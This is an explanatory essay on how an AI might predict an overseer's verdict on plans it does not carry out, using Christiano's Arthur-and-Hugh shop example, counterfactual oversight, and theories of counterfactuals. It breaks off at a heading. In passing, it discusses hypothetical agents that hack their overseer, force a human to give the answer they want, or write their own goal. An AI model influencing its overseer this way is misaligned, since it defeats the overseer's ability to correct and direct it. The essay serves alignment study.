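# Asking an overseer how they would answer if an AI acted differently

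## What the question is and the three things it can mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on someone's behalf over months or years has to choose between plans, and it will carry out only one of them. Early steps can open up or close off later choices, so the AI can hardly judge a step without some view of what comes after it. Suppose its designers want a person's judgement to decide which plan is best. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, call that person the overseer. To compare two plans this way, the AI needs the overseer's opinion of both, including the one that will never happen. It needs an answer to the question "What would you say if the AI did A now and B later?"

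This is a counterfactual question, which asks what would be true if someone did something they do not do, or may not do. The "if" part is called the antecedent, and here it is the actions the AI hypothetically takes, A and then B. The wording leaves open when the overseer is speaking and whether they have lived through A and B by then, though people ask each other such questions all the time and rarely feel that anything is missing.

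### Arthur, Hugh and the shop

*Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed.

Suppose Arthur manages the affairs of Hugh, who owns a shop. Arthur can sell the shop now or keep it, and next year he can move Hugh to the coast or leave him where he lives. Hugh can rate each of these four plans from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good), either today, based on a description, or later, after he has lived with the result.

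| Plan | Hugh's rating today | Hugh's rating later, in the world where Arthur carried out that plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the shop, move to the coast | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sell the shop, stay | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Keep the shop, move to the coast | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Keep the shop, stay | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The eight numbers are invented, but what matters is that the top-rated option differs between the two columns. Today Hugh rates keeping the shop and staying highest, at 0.6, and selling up and moving at 0.4. After the event, the Hugh who sold and moved rates his life 0.9, while the Hugh who kept the shop and stayed still rates his 0.6. Arthur keeps the shop if it goes by today's ratings, but if it goes by the later ones it makes a sale that is hard to undo.

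Hugh's present verdict is what he says, or would say, today about a described plan, and his later verdict is what he would say after Arthur had acted. The gap between 0.4 and 0.9 has several possible explanations, and the later rating is 0.9 under each of them. Hugh may have feared that he would miss his customers and then found that he did not, in which case the later verdict rests on better information. He may simply have got used to the sea. Or Arthur may have spent the year persuading him.

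Christiano has Hugh rate plans on a scale, rather than just name the best one, because Arthur will usually be unsure what Hugh would say. He imagines Arthur at a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across, although a 1% risk of death may be far too high. Hugh has to mark down a wrong crossing much more heavily than needless caution, or else give the top rating to whatever was wisest before anyone knew the outcome. The numbers in the table therefore have to reflect how much better one plan is than another, as well as which is best.

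### Three readings

In the simplest reading, someone actually asks Hugh the question. Arthur describes a plan, and Hugh thinks it over and replies. His reply is a judgment made now, which anyone can record and hold Arthur to. But it is only as good as the description, since Hugh can't object to anything Arthur leaves out. Asking also takes Hugh's time. He can manage four plans, but ten successive yes-or-no choices make 1,024 possible plans, more than he will review.

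Arthur can instead predict what Hugh would say today if someone asked him, without actually asking. For the easy case, in which the AI can assign probabilities to ordinary English sentences, Christiano words the question as what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation, someone asked him to rate an action from 0 to 1, and he had a few hours to decide. The definition includes the time limit because Christiano worries that a Hugh who reflected for a very long time might end up with different priorities, or convinced that he was living in a simulation, whereas an answer after a few hours is close to real life. The definition of a present verdict therefore has to state the conditions under which Hugh would give it.

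Under this reading, the only change Arthur imagines is that someone asks Hugh. The shop is still unsold, and the sale is part of the description Hugh would hear, just as it would be if Arthur really consulted him.

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital, Christiano describes how a designer might tie such predictions to real answers. Each time the system needs guidance, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 flips. It consults a person only on heads, but either way it predicts what the person would tell it if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million decisions would consult someone about ten times, so one person could oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine had made in seconds. Christiano thinks any useful predictor can make these predictions, because as long as the system cannot foresee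 the coin flip, it only has to work out what the person will say given heads.

The remaining possibility is that Arthur predicts what Hugh's verdict would be a year or two later if Arthur had sold the shop and moved him. This is a much larger supposition, because Arthur has to work out how the sale would affect Hugh's income, how Hugh would fill his days, and whether he would make friends on the coast. Arthur then has to predict what Hugh would say about the plan after it had partly changed him.

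Asking Hugh and predicting his reply are both ways to find the entries in the left-hand column of the table, so they pick the same plan if Arthur predicts well. Predicting the later verdict is a way to find the entries in the right-hand column. The choice of plan in the example therefore depends on the date of the verdict. Whether Arthur asks Hugh or predicts his reply matters only when Arthur predicts badly.

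Hugh gives all four of today's ratings in one state of mind, but the four later ratings come from four versions of him, each of whom has lived through one plan and rates that one. Each version could also rate the other three plans, which would make sixteen later ratings, of which the table has only four. For example, the Hugh on the coast might give 0.2 to the life he left behind, or he might give it 0.9 as well and say that he would have been happy anywhere, and the right-hand column doesn't show which.

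This point matters for reading Christiano because he also discusses a case between the two columns, in which the AI cannot use ordinary English and must learn what approval is from examples. Arthur records what it observes, and Hugh may at any time rate any action for any past moment, including actions Arthur did not take. Arthur then picks the action it expects to be rated highest. Christiano notes on Arbital that Arthur is estimating what Hugh will say in the future, if he says anything at all. The same later Hugh therefore rates every option, and he is the Hugh of the future Arthur expects. If Arthur expects to sell and move, the man on the coast judges all four plans. The estimate thus depends on Arthur's forecast of its own conduct. Christiano was less comfortable with this case than with the others and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

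### Supposing that Arthur sells

To predict a later verdict, Arthur has to suppose that the AI sells the shop, and there are two standard ways to do this. He can use conditioning, where he treats the sale as a fact he has learned and takes into account what it suggests about its causes. Or he can use intervention, where he imagines the sale being set from outside, with its causes left as they were.

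Suppose Arthur sells a business only when its takings collapse. If it conditions on the sale, it will infer that the takings have probably collapsed and predict that Hugh will be relieved to be rid of the shop. If it intervenes, it will assume the shop is as healthy as it is today and predict that Hugh will walk past a thriving business he used to own. The later rating for selling and staying could be well above 0.5 under one method and well below it under the other. Stuart Armstrong compares these two methods with some others in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, where he calls intervention the "causal" counterfactual and conditioning the "evidential" one.

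Present verdicts have some of the same difficulty. When Hugh hears about a plan to sell the shop, he has to assume that it is failing or thriving unless Arthur tells him which. He may even take the question as a hint. If Arthur consults him only when something is wrong, a question about selling is evidence that the shop is in trouble. Christiano's coin removes the hint but doesn't fill the gap in the description. Nothing about the shop makes heads more likely, so learning that the coin came up heads reveals nothing about the shop, and conditioning on heads gives the same prediction as setting the coin by hand. This reasoning doesn't carry over to Arthur's decision to sell, because that decision isn't made by a coin.

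### Answers that the AI can reach

Both kinds of verdict can be inputs to a reward learning process, which is a rule that turns what an AI observes, including people's answers, into the goal it pursues. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a process uninfluenceable when the goal depends only on facts about the AI's surroundings that its actions can reveal but cannot change. They illustrate this with an envelope. If a new AI is told to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can find out what the goal is but cannot change it. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that people would have put there in an hour if they had never switched it on, it again cannot change the goal. It can still put its own message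 in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

The later ratings in the shop example are like the envelope that someone fills in an hour's time, because Hugh gives them after a year of Arthur's management. Today's ratings are more like the envelope from an hour ago, provided that "today" means before Arthur has had any chance to influence Hugh. The table has no counterpart to the last envelope, which would hold what Hugh would say next year if there had been no Arthur. A future verdict can therefore still be beyond the AI's influence, if we suppose that the AI is absent.

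### Where the question came from

Christiano's essays on approval and oversight, which he began publishing in 2014, start from everyday machine learning. Engineers commonly train a system on examples that people have labelled, and often keep labelling new ones after release. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he proposes that the overseer rate a few of the system's decisions, picked at random after the system has made them. A system that cannot predict which decisions will be picked has to treat every decision as one the overseer may rate. Christiano considers this a stricter version of existing practice, and considers talk about what a person would say a more exact description of it.

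Armstrong started from value learning, in which an AI learns its values from people over time instead of being given them at the start. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, because an agent that already has values has a reason to influence which values it will be taught.

Armstrong and Christiano argued the point in the comments on Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Armstrong's example was a robot that can deliver to a person's home or office, uses less energy delivering to the home, and has a goal defined by whether "the human says home delivery, if asked". He wrote that such a robot will force the human to say "home delivery" if it can. Christiano replied that this was a very odd way to set the robot up, and that a sensible design would treat the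 person's preferences as fixed before the robot's first action and their words only as evidence of those preferences. Armstrong said he had yet to see a decent proposal of that kind. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "if asked", which doesn't specify when the person is asked. If they are asked before the robot does anything, the robot can't force their answer. Armstrong was evidently thinking of an answer given afterwards.

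Writers have taken four positions on the question. The first is that it makes sense, because predicting what a person would say is like any other prediction, and that an AI with long plans needs the answers. The second is that the question is incomplete and has no single answer until somebody states what else would be different if the AI did A. More sceptical writers think that the person has no settled answer about a life they have not lived, so there is no correct answer to predict. Others would ask the overseer a different question. A writer can hold more than one of these positions. Armstrong's essay on counterfactuals argues that the question is incomplete, but he wrote it to help designers use such questions safely.

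## The case that long plans need such answers

The case for such questions starts with the fact that the value of a first step depends on the best step available after it. In the shop example, if Arthur sells the shop and leaves Hugh where he lives, Hugh will later rate the result 0.5, which is worse than the 0.6 he would give to keeping the shop and staying. Selling is the best first step only because Arthur could move Hugh to the coast a year later, and Hugh would then rate the result 0.9. To decide whether to sell, Arthur needs to know that rating before it has sold anything.

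### Working backwards

A planner deals with this by working backward. For each situation it could be in next year, Arthur finds the better of the two options and assigns that option's rating to the first step that leads there. Then it compares the first steps.

| First step | Best continuation by today's ratings | Best continuation by later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the shop | Move, 0.4 | Move, 0.9 |
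| Keep the shop | Stay, 0.6 | Stay, 0.6 |

Arthur keeps the shop if it goes by today's ratings and sells if it goes by the later ones. Either way it uses four ratings, although only one of the four plans will happen. Hugh can give today's ratings in an afternoon, but nobody can ever observe all four later ones, because each would come from a different later Hugh and only one of them will exist.

The number of unused judgements grows quickly. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 plans, and Arthur carries out one. The plans contain 11,111 points where Arthur would have to choose, and it will reach five of them. If Hugh spent five minutes on each plan, he would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Clever search methods can drop most branches early, but they first need some estimate of how each branch would end.

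Working backwards also assumes that Arthur will choose by today's ratings in a year's time, as it does in the middle column. But Arthur may well consult Hugh again then. Suppose that Hugh, once the shop is gone, can't face leaving his friends and rates staying above moving. Arthur will follow those new ratings, so selling the shop leads to staying, which Hugh today rates at only 0.3. Even an AI that goes entirely by present ratings may therefore have to predict later ones in order to predict its own conduct.

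Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, has tried to formalise something close to this in her notes on dialogic reinforcement learning, a design in which an AI both questions its user and acts for them. Users change their minds in ways that no simple updating rule captures, so she treats the problem as a game with one player for every possible history of actions and observations. Each player judges by the beliefs and preferences the user would have at that point, and the AI looks for an equilibrium among the players. Most players represent versions of the user that the AI will never meet. When the AI decides whether to wait or to do something irreversible, such as the sale in Hugh's case, it also relies on the present user's opinion of how much better their later beliefs will be.

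### An agent that follows approval

Christiano's approval-directed agent does less planning than this, at least on the surface, because it considers single actions rather than whole plans. On Arbital, he describes it as predicting how Hugh, if he understood the situation, would answer the question "on a scale from 0 to 1, how good is the action a?"

The real Hugh may not understand the situation, so the question is already about a better-informed Hugh. Christiano also allows the imagined Hugh powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight fits poorly with the rest, because Hugh would have to know how the sale turned out, and his answer would then be close to a verdict given afterwards.

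Hugh now has to do much of the looking ahead. On Arbital, Christiano advises him to rate action a above action b if he expects a to have better consequences. To rate the sale, Hugh therefore has to consider what Arthur would do next, which depends on what Hugh would approve of next year. Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly will add up to conduct he approves of as a whole. But coherence is a demanding condition. If Hugh approves the sale because he looks forward to moving to the coast, then disapproves of the move a year later, he ends up in the same town without a shop, even though he approved every step taken. MONA, a training method discussed in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), similarly pairs a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted human judge.

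Hugh can still tell Arthur his ultimate goal. A comment on Arbital gives the example of a user who says "paint all the cars pink". The AI treats this as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and painting the cars successfully is only one of the things the user would weigh. If Hugh said he wanted to live by the sea, this would count in favour of selling the shop, but it wouldn't make every sale acceptable.

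Christiano remarked in a discussion of the essay that his proposal requires Hugh to provide "counterfactual" ratings for actions that Arthur did not choose. If Hugh rated only the actions Arthur took, Arthur would learn one rating per decision, and nothing would correct its guesses about the alternatives. When an action would change Hugh, it also matters which version of him supplies the ratings, as in Christiano's example of an agent that can either do nothing or hack its overseer.

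In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest on reflection. He argues that rating an action is far easier than rating a whole future, which might require knowledge humanity doesn't yet have. He thinks that to guide an AI's action, such as a step in a long plan, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows but nothing more.

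Christiano's example is an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To get the AI to choose as well as it can, a person only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. They don't have to reflect for long enough to find out which box it is in. Similarly, Hugh would only need to judge the sale as well as Arthur could, without foreseeing his life on the coast. That is much easier, although Arthur may know more about a five-step plan than Hugh can take in over a few hours. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions will be no better than the weaker of the two could make, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them.

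Christiano says on Arbital that what he is describing may be incoherent, and may have its attractive properties only in the sense that a four-sided triangle has them. He says he can't really dispel that concern there, and offers some partial definitions instead. The simplest is the question in plain English. At the other extreme, he imagines a system that can assign probabilities only to exact statements, such as that a given algorithm returns a given output for a given input. He had also written definitions of approval for that case, but was hesitant about them.

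In the later essay on Arbital, Christiano explains that the definition of V leaves open what counts as "the user" and what counts as "reflection", and he calls the second a tricky philosophical problem. He prefers to avoid both questions by having a real person do the reflecting in some cases and training the system on the results.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

The coin flip is the best answer to the four-sided triangle worry because it ties the word "would" to something that actually happens. The coin lands heads 0.001% of the time, and when it does, the system consults someone, though the answer may arrive long after the decision.

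At that rate, ten million decisions lead to about 100 consultations. If the person spends three hours on each, they work for 300 hours, or less than eight weeks. All the other decisions rely only on predictions.

Nobody will ever find out what the person would have said about a decision that came up tails, but predictions about those decisions can still be right or wrong. The coin divided the ten million decisions at random, so the 100 with answers differ from the rest only by chance. A claim about an unasked case is then a claim about how the person answers cases of that kind when the system does ask, much as pollsters use a random sample to learn about voters they didn't call. A hundred answers may be too few to test predictions about rare decisions, but they are enough to define what a correct prediction would be. In symbols, if x is the context and V the verdict, the system makes an ordinary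 conditional prediction by estimating E[V | x, heads], the average verdict in that context when the coin comes up heads.

Christiano writes on Arbital that real consultations are useful because they give the predictor a concrete experiment to predict. A better predictor might not need them, and the designers could tell it to "predict what Bob would say, if we had trained him to oversee you". He calls this a more extreme counterfactual, and nobody can sample from it because Bob is never trained.

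He also gives two practical reasons to keep the rate above zero. A person who steps in once a century will have forgotten the job, and a weak system needs plenty of answers to learn from. A more capable system can use indirect evidence. For example, if it hears someone ask for care with some boxes, it can infer that they would object to any plan that involves dropping the boxes.

In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turns the idea into a procedure that he says someone could program with existing tools, though he doubts it would perform well. One learning system proposes an action, which goes ahead in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, a second learning system decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator, helped by further agents of the same kind, scores both the proposal and the challenge as good or bad. Because the two systems train only on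 scored rounds, they in effect choose as if they will be scored.

After a scored round, the system discards the action and asks for a new one. Operators therefore score each action when it is proposed and never score what followed from it.

Christiano reports on Arbital that he used to think training by humans could only give an AI extra information about a goal that its designers had defined in some other way. Thinking through random oversight largely persuaded him that human judgements could be part of the definition of correct behaviour. In his Arbital essay on concrete agents, he concedes that all such systems define correct behaviour by what the user "would have done", and that no formal argument shows this to be safe. He mentions the odd possibility that a learner might suspect it is running in a simulation and predict the simulated user, who could behave quite differently from the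 real one.

### Predicting someone who plans

The coin determines what counts as a correct prediction, but a machine still has to make one. Christiano listed two problems to study in a project: the harm an AI might do by mispredicting its operator, and how to help operators judge matters too complex for them to reason about unaided. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) gives a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project. On Arbital, he is fairly relaxed about prediction, because the predictor never needs more than human ability and so will be good enough by the time AI is broadly as capable as people.

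Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, raised another argument in an online exchange, crediting it to Nate Soares and adding that she wasn't sure what to make of it. If the overseer's answer comes from planning, a machine could in principle predict it by simulating the overseer physically, but this would take far too much computation. The machine might instead work out what the overseer is aiming at and plan towards the same end itself. Designers who want to trust such predictions would then have to understand how the machine plans, and the machine might have to solve theoretical problems that people who study correct planning have run into.

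The first reply was that many methods lie between these two. A model far simpler than a person's brain can predict much of what they do, and a learning system should not need a purpose-built planning faculty to predict planners, just as it doesn't need a weather faculty to predict the weather. Taylor answered that people use some thoughts to decide which further thoughts are worth having. Someone answering a complex mathematical question breaks it into parts, and a system that predicts their answer might have to do the same. If it chooses unhelpful parts, it will make no progress without a huge amount of hardware. She thought this was clear for a person who thinks for two weeks, but less clear for one who thinks for a minute, when recognising a familiar pattern might be enough.

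Christiano gives Hugh a few hours, which falls between the two. This is slightly awkward for his scheme, because the longer thought that makes Hugh's verdict on a complicated plan worth having also forces the predictor to do more planning of its own.

The two sides ended up closer than they began. Taylor accepted that a system could probably learn to plan without anyone understanding how, so designers needn't build planning in by hand. She still worried about safety. She wrote that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a somewhat accurate one might be very good at planning and only mediocre at working out what people are planning for. It might predict well throughout training and afterwards occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

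Other comments in the exchange treated a predictor with a faulty theory of decision-making as a minor problem. They argued that for any such predictor, a similar one with a better theory should exist and predict better, and that the system can switch once a few examples distinguish the two. This seems right for faults that show up in the answers people give. It helps less with a fault that appears only in plans nobody asked about, and people ask about very few plans.

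### From "if you had been asked" to "if I had acted differently"

The coin gives a clear meaning to "if you had been asked", but Arthur doesn't flip a coin to decide whether to sell. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copies of Arthur manage 1,000 shops, of which 100 are failing and 900 are thriving, and that they sell 90 of the failing shops and 10 of the thriving ones. A year later, the owners of the failing shops rate the sale 0.8 and the owners of the thriving ones rate it 0.3, so the average rating is 0.75. If the copies had sold all 1,000 shops and the owners had reacted in the same way, the average would have been 0.35. Either average could reasonably be taken as what an owner would say if Arthur sold, and the coin doesn't help us choose between them.

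Arthur can forecast better if it knows that Hugh's shop is thriving, because then it can look only at the ten thriving shops that Arthurs sold. But something led the Arthurs to sell those ten and keep the other 890. If the owners of those ten were all longing to retire, 0.3 is too optimistic a forecast for Hugh, who doesn't want to retire. And if no Arthur ever sells a thriving shop, there are no cases to look at.

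Present verdicts avoid most of this trouble. Arthur can tell Hugh that the shop is thriving, describe the sale and the move, and predict what Hugh would say if asked, all without anyone selling anything. So the coin supports the first position well for a planner that uses today's ratings, but much less for one that uses the later ratings, which are the ones that would show whether Hugh was wrong to fear the coast.

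For the harder case, Kosoy suggests in her notes that the user can treat the AI's policy, meaning the rule that fixes what it does in every situation, as one of their own actions. The user programs the AI, so in some sense they choose its policy. They have beliefs about what would happen under each policy, and the AI takes over these beliefs. Hugh can then imagine having installed an Arthur that sells the shop, rather than imagining that the Arthur he owns, which was going to keep the shop, somehow sells it.

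Kosoy passes these beliefs to the AI through an imaginary opponent named Murphy, who guesses the AI's policy. The world then behaves as the user would expect under the guessed policy, but if the AI departs from the guess, it receives the maximum reward forever. The AI values each policy by the worst that Murphy can do to it. Since a wrong guess only rewards the AI, the worst case is a correct guess, and each policy gets the value that the user's beliefs imply. When a commenter objected to the everlasting reward, Kosoy replied that she was not sure she liked it either, though it didn't seem that bad to her.

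Her proposal defines "if I had acted differently" as "if you had installed a different AI", and this works as intended so long as Hugh regards that choice as free. If he believes that only owners in difficulty would install an Arthur that sells, then he will assume the shop is failing when he considers that policy.

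## The case that the question is incomplete until it says what else would differ

The owners' average rating for a sale was 0.75 or 0.35, depending on which shops the copies of Arthur sold. On the view that the question is incomplete, neither number is a mistake, because there is nothing definite to predict until somebody states what else would be different if Arthur sold.

### Nearest worlds

Ordinary "if" sentences have the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1947 example of an unstruck match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only if there is oxygen in the room, the match is dry, and other conditions hold, with no obvious end to the list. We can't keep all the actual facts, since one of them is that the match is unlit. Goodman considered keeping only the facts that would still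 hold if someone had struck the match, but saw that this explains one counterfactual by means of others. Arthur has the same problem when it supposes a sale. It must drop the fact that Hugh owns the shop, and decide which other facts to drop with it.

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) proposed testing an "if" sentence by adding the "if" part to your beliefs, changing your other beliefs only as much as consistency requires, and checking whether the rest of the sentence would then be true. His matching account of truth uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the world where A is true and that otherwise differs least from ours. A selection function f takes A and the actual world and returns that single world.

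His example is wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The world he has in mind has the same history up to yesterday and the same boss with the same habits. He can gather evidence about that world by watching the boss respond to someone else's request or asking the secretary what mood the boss was in. So a question about an unsold shop can be worth asking, because what Arthur knows about the real Hugh is evidence about the Hugh who has lost his shop, provided f picks a world where Hugh is much the same.

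But logic alone doesn't determine f. Stalnaker compares it to the range of people covered by a word like "everyone", which speakers work out from context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much context matters with two sentences from W. V. Quine. One says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and the other says he would have used catapults. Either is sensible in the right conversation, but a program that receives only the sentence doesn't have that context.

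David Lewis's 1973 account, which is close to Stalnaker's, measured the nearness of worlds by their overall similarity. Kit Fine objected with a case about President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's account seemed to make that conditional false. In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking what makes a world near, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature matters most, then matching our history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small breaches. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing.

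In Hugh's case, the ranking implies that the shop thrives as it does now until just before the sale, when some small irregularity makes Arthur sell, and events follow from there. The ranking does not allow Arthur to reason back from the sale to a collapse in takings. Philosophers call such reasoning backtracking, and people do it all the time in conversation. For example, someone might naturally say, "If Arthur had sold, the shop would have been in trouble, because it never sells a healthy one."

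Even without backtracking, Lewis's ranking leaves some cases open. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin, it lands heads, and a friend tells you that you would have won if you had bet on heads. The friend seems right, but only if we hold fixed the coin toss, which came after you declined. Lewis admitted he didn't know what to make of such cases. Hugh's case could easily raise the same problem. If house prices on the coast happened to fall in April, most people would say they would also have fallen if Arthur had sold the shop in March, and Hugh's verdict on the move might depend on that.

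Stalnaker and Lewis also disagreed about whether exactly one of "would" and "would not" must hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* uses the example of two composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? Stalnaker's theory always selects a single nearest world, so either he would have been or he would not. Lewis allowed ties for nearest, and where the tied worlds disagree, both "would" and "would not" are false. His view has trouble explaining why most people give a 50% chance that a fair coin nobody tossed would have landed heads if tossed, since it implies that the claim is false. Mandelkern's *Talking About Worlds* (2018) argues from judgements of this kind that Stalnaker was right.

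The dispute matters less for an AI than it might seem. Suppose Hugh would rate a sale 0.8 if the buyer kept his name above the door and 0.2 otherwise, and nothing about the present settles whether the buyer would keep it. On Lewis's view, it is then false that Hugh would be pleased and also false that he wouldn't. But Arthur needs an expected rating, and if the two outcomes are equally likely, it can use 0.5 whichever philosopher is right. Averaging doesn't help with the choice of background facts, because the chances depend on that choice. For example, a failing shop probably attracts a different sort of buyer, which would change the chance that Hugh's name stays above the door.

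### Four ways to suppose that Arthur sold

Armstrong's essay *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* uses the example of a juror. During a trial, a journalist blurts out that the accused, RM, took part in a street brawl with a gang. The judge tells the jury to act as if RM hadn't. The brawl would be strong evidence of bad character, and combined with the other evidence, bad character would all but prove his guilt. Armstrong describes four ways the juror could suppose that there was no brawl.

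A causal counterfactual disconnects the brawl from its causes and sets it to false. The juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said and now has to explain it, perhaps as a conspiracy to blacken RM's name. Since people don't usually frame the guilty, the juror ends up thinking RM is innocent, for a reason the judge never intended. Armstrong considers this a general fault, because unlikely suppositions require unlikely explanations, which have consequences of their own.

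Suppose that Arthur kept a thriving shop in March, and in October someone asks what Hugh would say if Arthur had sold it. Arthur leaves the March takings as they were and supposes that it sold the shop instead. But Arthur has also seen Hugh open the shop every morning since. If it keeps that fact fixed too, it must suppose that the buyer hired Hugh as manager or that the sale was a sham, and Hugh would hardly object to a sale that changed nothing.

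This trouble comes from keeping the later observations, and a standard procedure avoids it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) describes this procedure, which is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The reasoner uses everything observed to infer the background facts, sets the action by hand, and then works out again whatever follows from it. Hugh's mornings in the shop come after the sale, so Arthur works them out again and they disappear. The journalist's outburst disappears in the same way.

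*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* raises a further objection that this repair does not answer. RM belongs to a gang, and all its members took part in the brawl. If membership led to the brawl, removing his part in it without changing its causes leaves him in the gang. If the brawl was his initiation, removing his part in it means he never joined. The result depends on which direction of causation is assumed. Poor takings might lead Arthur to sell, or Arthur's plan to sell might lead it to order less stock and so reduce the takings. Either account could explain why low takings and a decision to sell occur together, but only in the second would deciding to sell have reduced the takings.

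An evidential counterfactual cuts no causal links, so supposing that one fact were different can mean revising beliefs about what led to it. RM has a gang tattoo, and if he wasn't in the brawl he can't have been in the gang, so the juror may have to believe that someone tattooed him in his sleep. Likewise, if Arthur sells only failing shops, then to imagine selling this one it would have to suppose that the takings had collapsed by March. But the bank statements show healthy takings, so Arthur would also have to suppose that somebody had forged them, and would then imagine a Hugh who is worried about who tampered with his accounts.

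With the closest-world method, the juror sets aside some of his observations. He imagines an ordinary trial in which the journalist and the judge said nothing about a brawl and RM has no tattoo. He knows this isn't the trial he attended, but he doesn't have to imagine a conspiracy. Arthur would likewise disregard the mornings since March and imagine an ordinary sale. The method needs a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for another time. In Hugh's case, the answer depends on whether that measure puts a healthy shop with one uncharacteristic decision closer to the actual world than a failing shop with a typical one. Lewis's ranking does, because the healthy shop preserves more of the past. Someone who regards Arthur's selling rule as fixed would put the failing shop closer.

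The closest-model method is for people whose knowledge makes a supposition hard to entertain. A juror who watched the brawl would have to discard much of his own experience to deny it, so Armstrong suggests that he reason as a juror with no special knowledge would. Armstrong makes the same point with dinosaurs. Most of us can easily suppose that they died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist who has spent a career with evidence for 66 million finds it much harder. The method doesn't suit Hugh's case, though, if it means replacing him with a typical shopkeeper. It may be easy to predict how shopkeepers in general feel about selling up, but the designers wanted Hugh's judgement.

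Armstrong concludes that the right way to suppose a fact were different depends on why someone is asking, so naming the fact and its new value isn't enough. A court wants a fair trial, whereas Arthur wants to know what would follow from a decision it could have taken in March. Arthur's purpose suggests keeping everything it knew before the decision, setting the decision by hand and working out the rest. A comment under Armstrong's essay proposes a similar approach for jurors, in which a separate reasoner receives only an approved list of observations. Another comment points out that most of the difficulty remains, since a program still has to find the model of the world that common sense would use.

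### Closing for a week

The readings can give very different answers, as a smaller decision shows. Suppose Arthur closes the shop for a week only when Hugh is ill, which happens in one week out of five. Hugh rates the closure 0.9 when he is ill, because he is glad of the rest, but would rate it 0.1 if he were well. A separate program has to predict Hugh's ratings from records that list closures and ratings but not his health.

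If the program conditions on a closure, it looks at the weeks when the shop was closed. Hugh was ill in all of them, so it predicts 0.9. If it intervenes, it leaves Hugh's health as it would have been anyway, with a 0.2 chance of illness:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

Suppose Hugh rates an ordinary open week 0.5. A planner that relied on the 0.9 forecast would close the shop every week, and the average rating would drop to 0.26. The forecast was accurate as long as Arthur closed only for illness, but the planner makes it wrong by acting on it.

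The same words have a third reading. If the shop stayed open this week, Hugh must have been well, so he would have rated a closure *this* week 0.1. "If Arthur closed the shop" can therefore lead to a rating of 0.9, 0.26 or 0.1, each of which is correct for some version of the question. Since 0.5 lies between 0.9 and the other two, what Arthur does depends on which version is used.

Schulte and Poupart give a similar example from hockey. A player shoots if and only if he is healthy and close to the goal, and he scores if the goalkeeper is unfit as well. Each of these conditions has a probability of 1/2. A coach who can't see the player's health watches him shoot from close range and rightly gives him a 1/2 chance of scoring, because the shot shows that he is healthy. If the coach orders a shot from the same spot, the chance is 1/4. If the player didn't shoot from there, he was unhealthy, so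 he would have had no chance of scoring had he shot.

Their main argument is that these gaps close for a learner that can see what the agent acted on. In symbols, let Y be the outcome, A the action, and X a set of observations that includes every direct cause of the action. Writing do(A = a) for an action set from outside, they show that

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

Once we know everything that led to an action, we learn nothing more about its causes from the action itself. The player knows whether he is fit, so for him both chances are 1/2. Schulte and Poupart conclude that an agent that learns from its own experience can use ordinary conditional probabilities as causal ones, because it has access to the causes of its own actions. The danger arises when an agent learns from someone else's records. One of their examples is a driving program trained on drone footage that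 doesn't show the tail lights that made the drivers brake.

This reply works when the records contain everything Arthur acted on. If the designers add Hugh's health to the records, the program predicts 0.9 for a closure in a week of illness, whether it conditions or intervenes. But if Arthur listened to Hugh's voice and the program reads only transcripts, the two predictions may differ again. Schulte and Poupart also set aside questions asked in hindsight, which take the actual outcome into account. Suppose Hugh was well and still gave an open week only 0.2. That suggests he is tired of the shop and might have enjoyed a closure more than usual. To use that evidence, the program needs a model of how his mood affects both ratings, and conditional probabilities don't supply one even to an agent that sees everything it acted on.

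### Actions the AI never takes

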